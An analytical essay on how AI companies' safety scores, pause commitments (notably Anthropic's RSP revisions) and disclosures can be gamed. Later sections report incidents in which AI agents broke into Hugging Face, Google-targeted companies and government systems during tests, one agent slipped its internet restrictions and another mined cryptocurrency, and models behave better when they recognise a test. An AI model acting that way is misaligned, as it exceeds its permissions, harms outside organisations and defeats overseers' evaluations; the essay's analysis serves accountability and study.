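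Unpaid testers depend on the companies too. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, as saying that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told FLI that an outside tester had had continuous access for more than two weeks. Both accounts can be true, because FLI asks only for the longest access any tester had. A company that gives one tester two weeks and five others two days can truthfully give the same answer as one that gives all six two weeks.

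Control over publication could matter more than payment. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of five testers independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The chance that all five miss it is about 1%, so anyone who reads all five reports will almost certainly learn of the flaw. But the chance that at least one tester misses it is about 92%. A company that could choose a single report to publish would therefore nearly always have one that missed the flaw, just as a company with 27 versions on Arena would nearly always have one with a lucky score.

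FLI's evidence doesn't show that any company has done this. OpenAI requires its testers to get approval before they publish pre-release results, but METR has published such work and stated that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. Anthropic lets testers publish their findings after it reviews and possibly redacts them. Some government testers prefer to keep their findings private, so an unpublished result may be the tester's choice.

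The companies' own tests get less outside scrutiny. FLI found no independent review of them at any of the nine companies, and no human uplift trials of the current flagship models. These trials compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic had run them on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on Claude Opus 4.7, the model that FLI assessed. A company may skip an expensive trial because the model differs little from the last one or because it fears the result, and outsiders can't tell which from the missing trial alone.

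OpenAI and Meta both disclosed whether outside tests came before or after broad internal use, although the index's text says only OpenAI did. Meta reported in its survey answers that its outside tests had finished first. The order matters more than it used to. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing and before any public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a dangerous model could now do harm during training or internal tests, so the public launch is no longer the barrier that counts. A company can earn full credit for outside testing that finishes just before launch, even if that is too late to protect against harm the model does from inside the company.

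### Models that behave differently under test

A model can raise its own safety score without anyone at the company intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a language model may learn in training to tell a test from ordinary use. Chan told Axios that models are starting to recognise when they are being evaluated, which leaves testers to guess how such a model would behave outside a test. Some companies check for this, and Apollo Research examined Meta's model for it. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its score will be too high even if the company reports its results honestly and in full.

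### Is "adversarial" too broad?

Adversarial Goodhart covers private tests on Arena and hospitals that cancelled operations, and it could be stretched to include models that behave well only under test. Critics object that a category this broad explains little. The other three categories describe how the link between a measure and its goal fails, while this one describes who made it fail. Manheim and Garrabrant's account partly supports the objection, because the adversaries they describe work through regressional, extremal or causal effects. A company that publishes the best of 27 noisy scores is exploiting a regressional effect, and one that polishes its report is exploiting a causal one.

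Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes a rival scheme with no separate category for adversaries. It treats every Goodhart failure as a rater's mistake about causes. The rater can be wrong about which things affect which, about the form of the effect, or about how randomness is distributed. Opponents are only one reason a correct picture goes out of date, alongside ordinary changes in the environment. On this view, a rater who understood how companies would respond would never be surprised by them.

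A company that knows how it will be judged differs from a changing environment because it searches for the weakest point in the index. Suppose an index has 37 indicators, and gaining a point takes 10 units of effort on 36 of them and 1 unit on the last. The average is about 9.8 units, which sounds demanding, but a company that wants an easy point will use the last indicator. Ordinary change isn't directed at that indicator, so a rater who faces companies has to worry about the worst flaw in the index rather than the typical one.

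Fixes to an indicator also stop working sooner because companies can adapt to them, whereas the wind doesn't adapt when an engineer corrects a gauge that reads too low in storms. If Arena limited each company to three private versions, as Singh and colleagues recommend, a company could first test more versions on its own users and then submit the three they liked best.

The category is most useful if it depends on whether a company knew the measure before it acted and whether it controlled what the rater saw, not on the company's intentions. Both conditions hold for FLI's survey. With Stanford's safety benchmarks, a company knows the tests in advance, but Stanford runs them and publishes the results.

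## Commitments that are kept, revised or emptied

Most promises in companies' safety frameworks, such as promises to pause, have the form "if our model can do X, we will do Y first". Until a model can do X, outsiders can't tell whether a company means its promise, whereas a safety test gives a result as soon as somebody runs it.

### What a promise tells outsiders

Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to keep or break a promise to pause. If every company would sign such a promise, outsiders learn nothing from a signature. If 90% of the companies that would keep the promise sign it, and 60% of those that would break it also sign, a signature raises the probability that the company will keep it from 50% to 60%. That probability stays at 60% until the condition for pausing is met. If the condition has a 10% chance of being met each year, there is a 73% chance that the promise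 is still untested after three years.

A conditional promise has a trigger, an action, and someone who judges whether the trigger has been met. In a safety framework, the company usually chooses all three and can change any of them, so a promise can have four outcomes.

| What the company does | What outsiders read | What happens when the danger arrives | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | The same text | The company acts as promised | Improvement, if it would not have acted anyway |
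| Revises it openly | A new text, marked as changed | The company follows the new text | Retreat if the text is weaker |
| Moves the trigger | The same promise with a new definition of the danger | The company acts later, or never | Gaming, if readers still give credit for the old promise |
| Empties it | The same text | The company does something that fits the words but adds no protection | Gaming |

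A company that openly weakens a promise may become less safe, but it isn't gaming the indicator, because it gives up the credit for the promise. Emptying a promise is harder to detect because the indicator doesn't change.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

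Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Companies did badly on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses (34%) and worst on protecting model weights. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the one for sharing non-public information with the government.

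The paper's headline average for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. Palantir's three answers account for the difference of about six points, because they score zero in the text and full marks in the score sheet. Weight security ranks last either way.

A company got a point only if Wang and colleagues found a document the company had published that showed it had done what the question asked. They used no leaks, journalism or outside analysis. But the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a zero under the other seven doesn't show that a company broke its commitment. A score of 23% for weight security would result if 23% of companies protected their weights and all of them said so, or if 92% did and only a quarter of those said so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without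 leaving public evidence, and that publishing too much about security could weaken it.

A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Fourteen companies got all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images, as many points as Apple earned in total, but many of the fourteen make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them, because the White House had never said what would be enough.

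The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which a company would do anyway to sell them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The commitments have therefore never applied to a company that has released nothing stronger since then.

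To close this gap, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether signing changed what they did. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists each commitment next to the actions the company says fulfil it. Such a page makes checking easier, but a company could list only things it was already doing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The industry's best-known promise is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Each level is a numbered set of safeguards. ASL-3 includes protection against theft by non-state attackers, and ASL-4 was to include protection against theft by states.

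Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Applies by default, though Anthropic may lower the required safeguards if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones | Applies only in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
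| If the evidence is unclear | Treat the model as over the threshold | No duty to delay without clear or strong evidence that a scenario applies |
| Security once AI can dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious research projects on security, with protection against states as a recommendation to the industry |
| Reports on risk | Key material on testing and release | A full risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

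The old promise was less strict than its reputation. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately, the company only had to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime, and Anthropic judged what was acceptable. It had also left ASL-4 largely undefined. From version 2.0 (October 2024), a footnote said that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Even so, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research organisation GovAI's website, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

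Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match them before it goes ahead.

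Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic expects that situation, since it justifies the change by describing a world where careful developers stop and careless ones continue. The conditions for the second scenario are also hard to meet. If four rivals were close and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, there would be a 41% chance that all four could, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they could.

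Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they are dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments have moved slowly, and political attention has shifted to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company may be unable to achieve the higher-level safeguards alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

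Anthropic's example for the third reason doesn't quite support it. The company cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of its security levels, SL5, is "currently not possible". But the old policy's stated minimum was ASL-4, with a remark that more might be needed. Even the recommendations in version 3.0 that Anthropic calls ambitious are only for security roughly in line with SL4. The finding about SL5 therefore doesn't show that the old minimum was out of reach.

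### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic is not the only company to do this. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and that some of them had cited conditions about competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a clause similar to the footnote in Anthropic's old policy. Under it, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

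That clause and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy have opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it is well ahead or all its rivals behave well. If nobody knows what the rivals are doing, only OpenAI is bound. On paper, OpenAI's promise is stronger, but its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these decisions. FLI recommends ending that power.

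Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, said that if a model came near a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold or add further protocols. From February 2025 it described some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. FLI now asks the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, and says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce, and FLI counts it among the four companies that have since retreated.

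Clauses that release a company from its commitments when a rival is careless reinforce one another, because they give the careless rival influence over everyone else's safeguards. Anthropic warned of a similar effect if careful companies paused alone, saying that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". FLI notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have recently endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under terms that each can verify. None committed to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

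### Retreat, or a promise the company can keep?

FLI's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the reviewers' view of how much damage was done, but anyone can check the change itself by comparing the two versions.

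thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many close observers consider it a broken commitment. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The opposite reading is that Anthropic replaced a promise it would not have kept with smaller ones that it will.

The choice between the readings depends largely on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real pause would have been worth 10 points of safety, and that the new plans are worth 3 and have a 90% chance of happening. The new plans are then worth 2.7 points on average, so the old promise was better if Anthropic had more than a 27% chance of keeping it. An unreliable promise can therefore be worth more than a reliable but smaller one. The new text may still be more accurate, because readers who took the old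 promise at face value expected 10 points, and if the true chance was 20%, they should have expected 2.

Anthropic's record supports the value of hard promises. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 although it wasn't sure that its models had passed the threshold. This is the industry's clearest case of a kept promise, though the account is the company's own. Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable. It therefore kept the part of the promise it could afford. It withdrew another part, which might have been very expensive, before it had to fulfill it.

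The timing of version 3.0 looks worse than it is, because reaching the AI research threshold called AI R&D-4 would probably not have forced a pause under the old policy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. The old policy then called for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report for Claude Opus 4.6 that covers similar issues, focusing on the risk of sabotage by the model. The next threshold, which required at least ASL-4, might have forced a pause.

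The replacement consists mainly of the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of them. One was to launch research projects on security, which a company can do without making anything more secure, although Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects. The other was to produce an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

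The change to the pausing commitment is better described as a retreat. The new duty excludes the situation that Anthropic thinks likely, and doubt, which used to bind the company, now releases it. On reporting, the new policy requires more than the old one, and outsiders can check whether the reports appear on time. Anthropic also rejected the worst option, which was to empty the commitment by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy. It wrote that it could have done this, but that it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Critics would have found that much harder to notice than the changes Anthropic made.

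Anthropic's overall score in the index was 2.67 in the edition before the weakening and 2.66 in the edition after it. Gains elsewhere may have offset the loss, but a reader who followed only the score would not have learned that the highest-ranked company had withdrawn its best-known promise.

### Triggers that move

Smaller revisions deserve attention too, since a company can weaken a promise by changing only a definition. Anthropic is the easiest company to check for this because it publishes a log of changes to its policy. It would be unfair to count that openness against it.

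| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but no more promise to design tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | More kinds of disloyal employee outside the scope of ASL-3 security | Looser |
| April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
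| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated research, and fewer staff who see the full risk reports | Looser in part |

The first change followed a lapse. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, disclosed three other shortfalls, and doubled the three-month interval between tests. It argued that the shorter interval forced its staff to rush, which is plausible. The May 2025 change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that the standard first applied to a model. Anthropic made a fair argument for this change too, reasoning that the widespread misuse ASL-3 is meant to address is more likely to happen through tricks that defeat a model's safeguards than through theft by an insider.

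One useful way to test a new definition is to check whether the old and new wordings both cover the same hypothetical model. In February 2026, the threshold for novel weapons applied to a model that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. From May, it applied to a model that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists in making weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Neither version is simply looser, because a model that speeds up an expert team without replacing anyone could cross only the February threshold, while one that replaces a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the May one.

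The threshold for automated research matters more, because it also defines the "highly capable" models to which the two duties to delay and the requirement for outside review apply. In February it meant compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research can plausibly double the overall rate of progress. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, doubling the rate means about an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic adds that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, even if the tools made a dramatic difference.

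Anthropic defends this by saying the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, not steady progress. It had already said in April that it meant overall progress rather than researchers' productivity, and it called that change a clarification. But a company whose models now do much of its research could stay below this threshold for as long as other factors slow the field down, and its duties under the policy would not begin. These changes are all public, so they are revisions. They would become gaming if Anthropic or a rater kept citing the threshold as though it still had its earlier meaning.

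A commitment can also be emptied without any change of wording. FLI found that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds were empty commitments from the start. Anthropic's military limits are harder to judge. The company kept them when it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Later, according to FLI, chief executive Dario Amodei was asked about the company's possible part in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Whether that limit still has substance depends on how much the human decided, which Anthropic can't tell if it doesn't know how its system was used.

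### What companies did when the danger came close

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cyber capability, the highest in its framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release, with the model's full cyber capabilities open only to a small group of testers.

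OpenAI's partial pause is the closest any company has come to a public test of a promise to pause. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI has to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It stopped part of its work and put its own model in the category with the heaviest duties. But within about three weeks of its first warning, OpenAI also decided that the new safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can see that OpenAI paused but can't judge whether the pause lasted long enough.

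Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks. Neither of its two duties to delay mentions incidents. The pause is better explained as a use of the discretion Anthropic had reserved when it added to its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

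Both companies paused after public incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, so the pauses are limited evidence that the companies take their promises seriously. If a company that takes its promise seriously would pause after such an incident 95% of the time, and one that only fears bad publicity would pause 70% of the time, a pause raises the probability that the company is serious from 50% to only 58%. A pause over a danger that nobody outside the company knew about would be much stronger evidence. If the serious company would pause 80% of the time in that case and the other 10%, a pause would raise the probability from 50% to 89%.

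OpenAI's decisions in September fall between these cases. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to that incident, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) attributed it to earlier ones. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

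The shelved release is the strongest evidence of the three. OpenAI's own tests found the fault, so the company could probably have released the model without outsiders knowing about the fault beforehand, and it gave up a flagship product for at least some time. Still, it is not clean evidence, because OpenAI was already under investigation by a Senate committee chairman and the Federal Trade Commission, and another incident would have harmed it far more than usual. Cancelling a public release also does nothing about the danger inside the company, which the broader pause covers while it lasts. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the restart will be informative. Outsiders can then ask which safeguards are new and who besides OpenAI has tested them.

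## Disclosures that inform and disclosures that only look open

When OpenAI restarts its training, outsiders will learn about the new safeguards mainly from OpenAI. AI companies publish a lot about themselves, including terms of use, test results and descriptions of their security, but much of it would read the same whether or not the company was careful.

### What makes a disclosure informative

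A disclosure is informative if it could have come out badly for the company, outsiders can check it, and it would change a decision that some of them make. An announcement that a company is committed to safety meets none of these conditions, because a careless company would announce the same thing. Suppose a company asks its model for help with 500 dangerous tasks, publishes the tasks, and reports that the model helped with 12 of them. The number might have been 200, researchers can repeat the test, and a school choosing a chatbot may prefer a rival whose model helped with none.

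A disclosure can meet one condition and miss the others. If a company publishes test results only when it likes them, the published results will look good even if other tests went badly. A statement that a company keeps its model's weights on isolated machines matters a lot, but outsiders can't check it. Even test results can be hard to check. According to Axios, outside researchers often share a single connection to a model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large evaluation.

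### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford-led transparency index has had three editions since 2023. It covers foundation models, the large general models that many products run on. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed both to measure what companies shared and to encourage them to share more. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. The indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), the model and its risks, and how people use it.

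| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 100 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Companies wrote reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 7 companies wrote reports, researchers searched for the other 6 | 40.7 | 95 |

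The rise in scores in 2024 was largely a real gain in openness. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the old indicators and the old standard for earning a point, so new questions can't explain the rise. All eight companies that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. The researchers published the companies' reports, which each made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Although the companies received the same request, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

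Some of the rise may still come from information that the researchers overlooked in 2023. For the 2025 edition, they compared their own searches with an AI agent's. The agent found relevant information they had missed on about 13 indicators per company, though they also found information it had missed.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made some indicators stricter and others easier. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list those it specifically trained the model to have. On the other hand, a company that rents its computing power can now earn the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

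The list of companies changed too. Four were new to the index: Alibaba and DeepSeek, which averaged 29, and Midjourney and xAI, which scored 14 each. The 13 scores total about 529, so the other nine companies average about 49, and the newcomers account for roughly 8 of the 17 points by which the average fell. The remaining 9 points reflect the combined effect of the new indicators, the departure of five companies, the return to searching for information about companies that sent no report, and any real decline in disclosure.

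The evidence suggests that companies did become less open, though by well under 17 points. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not do so for a newer model. Meta submitted a report both times and lost 29 points, while Amazon lost 2 under the same new rules. Meta may have earned many of its old points on indicators that no longer exist, but with a gap that large, it probably also disclosed less. Half as many companies were willing to write a report.

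The 2025 results also show which kinds of information companies prefer to publish. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to their models, which are unlikely to embarrass them. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published risk tests when they released the model, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat those tests. None disclosed how much of the test material was already in the training data, which could show that a good result meant little. Wan and colleagues point out that test results help sell models, while reports on risks could invite lawsuits.

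Outside pressure does lead companies to publish more. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protect their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing this, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the new disclosures. Security experts can learn something from these descriptions, but a company is unlikely to publish one that makes it look careless, and outsiders can't inspect the machines to check.

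Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a company will publish only enough to avoid standing out, and it will probably start with the information it has least to lose by disclosing.

### Why the safer company may report more incidents

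People often judge a company by its known accidents, but an accident becomes known through the company only if somebody there notices it and the company then tells the public:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

| Company | Actual incidents | Detected | Disclosed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 90% | 90% | 8.1 |
| Careless | 20 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
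| Careless, with better monitoring | 20 | 90% | 20% | 3.6 |
| Careful, but more secretive | 10 | 90% | 20% | 1.8 |

The careful company has half as many incidents as the careless one and reports four times as many. If a rater only counts reports, the careless company will look worse after it improves its monitoring, although it will be better placed to prevent the next accident. The careful company can lower its reported count to 1.8 by reporting fewer incidents, but to reach that figure by becoming safer, it would have to cut its actual incidents from 10 to about 2.

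Outsiders can correct the ranking if they discover enough unreported incidents. If journalists, victims and researchers find half of the incidents that the companies miss or conceal, the public knows of about 9 incidents at the careful company and 11 at the careless one. With these figures, the careless company has the longer list only if outsiders find more than about 38% of the unreported incidents.

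The Future of Life Institute (FLI) faces this problem with the serious-incident indicator it added in 2026, which relies on publicly reported cases. Two of the cases are known because the companies published them. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. Alibaba's researchers described how ROME, an agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself), opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Most of the others came to light through lawsuits, prosecutors, journalists or security researchers.

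Under FLI's grading guidance for Current Harms, companies with no meaningful safety failures get an A and those with occasional moderate ones get a C. A reviewer who applied this to the list of known cases would favour companies that report little. To counter this, FLI also has reviewers consider whether the company was open about an incident and fixed the problem, and it gives credit for reporting serious incidents under a separate indicator in Information Sharing. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, the incident indicator in Current Harms would make up 1.9% of the overall score and the reporting indicator 1.7%.

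A company that already reports regularly has earned most of the available credit for reporting, so one more admission can hurt it more than it helps. Anthropic nevertheless received the highest Current Harms grade, a B-, so the panel doesn't seem to have punished it much for its disclosure.

### When silence is bad news

If openness can harm a company so much, outsiders might treat silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that sensible buyers will do this and that their suspicion will force nearly every seller to disclose. This is known as the unravelling argument.

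Suppose ten companies have safety levels from 1 to 10, and each can prove its level at no cost. If all are silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so the companies at 6 and above gain by publishing. The average of those still silent falls to 3, so the companies at 4 and 5 publish. The average then falls to 2, so the company at 3 publishes, followed by the company at 2. Only the least safe company gains nothing by publishing, and outsiders can infer its level from its silence.

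The argument assumes that companies lose little by publishing. If publishing hurts a company as much as a 3-point drop in its safety rating would, for example because of lawsuits, the process stops early. The companies at 8, 9 and 10 publish, and the other seven stay silent, with an average of 4. The company at 7 gains nothing by publishing, because the rise in its rating from 4 to 7 only offsets the harm. Outsiders who assume the worst about every silent company would badly underrate this one.

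It also assumes that each company knows its own level. Suppose half of the companies at every level have never measured theirs. Silence may then mean that a company doesn't know its level. The silent companies average about 4.6, so those that know they are at 4 or below can hide among the rest. This gives companies a reason not to find out. The problem is serious for incidents, because companies may have huge records that nobody has read. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for unrequested activity by its agents on other organisations' systems, and Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that it expects this to take months. A company that never started such a review could truthfully say it had nothing to announce.

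Outsiders must also notice when a company stays silent and react to it. Wan and colleagues left Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple out of the 2025 transparency index's ranking after the companies declined to take part, though Microsoft had taken part the year before. Readers looking for the least open company will find xAI and Midjourney at the bottom and may never think about the absent ones. The researchers had to limit their work somehow, and they did score six companies that had sent no report, but a well-known company could still avoid a low score by refusing to take part.

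Finally, the company may not be the only one deciding what to disclose. According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian news article that draws on the BBC's reporting, OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether and when to make an incident public, and several have asked for confidentiality. This policy respects the victims, but it prevents outsiders from telling how much of the silence is OpenAI's choice.

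The unravelling argument works best for questions that every company can easily answer. A company surely knows whether its outside testers finished before its staff began using a model widely, and whether its employees can report dangers anonymously. If it won't say, outsiders can reasonably think somewhat less of it, though they can't conclude that its practice is the worst in the industry. They should infer much less from a company's silence about incidents until they know whether it has looked for any.

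### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026 several companies acknowledged that their agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during security tests.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | How the public learned | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its agents | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 3 days after it ended |
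| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic's report of 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, in September | About 8 months |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it on 18 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agents and Australia's Medicare statistics | From March or earlier | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister, in September | At least 6 months |

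The first case came out fastest because the victim noticed it. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 8 to 13 July according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, and they ran their own code on 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI later conceded that it had missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. If the agents had attacked a less watchful organisation, the public might have learned of the attack much later.

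After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations went back to April. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed a fourth incident from January. Staff found that incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the testing nonprofit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

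Anthropic's report meets the conditions for an informative disclosure better than most. Its findings could have been unfavorable, and they were. Preparation for an outside review also exposed an error in the report. The report gives the number of transcripts the company searched, 141,000, so the three incidents found amount to about one in 47,000. Outsiders could compare that rate with a rival's if the rival published the same two numbers. The fourth case shows that the search detected at most three quarters of the incidents.

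Google's case resembles Anthropic's, but the public learned of it later. In a test in May, the fictional target had the same domain name as a real company, and a configuration error left the test connected to the internet. According to the newsletter article *The Tireless Threat*, Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used login details it found in a public repository to enter two others. Google confirmed the incident on 18 September.

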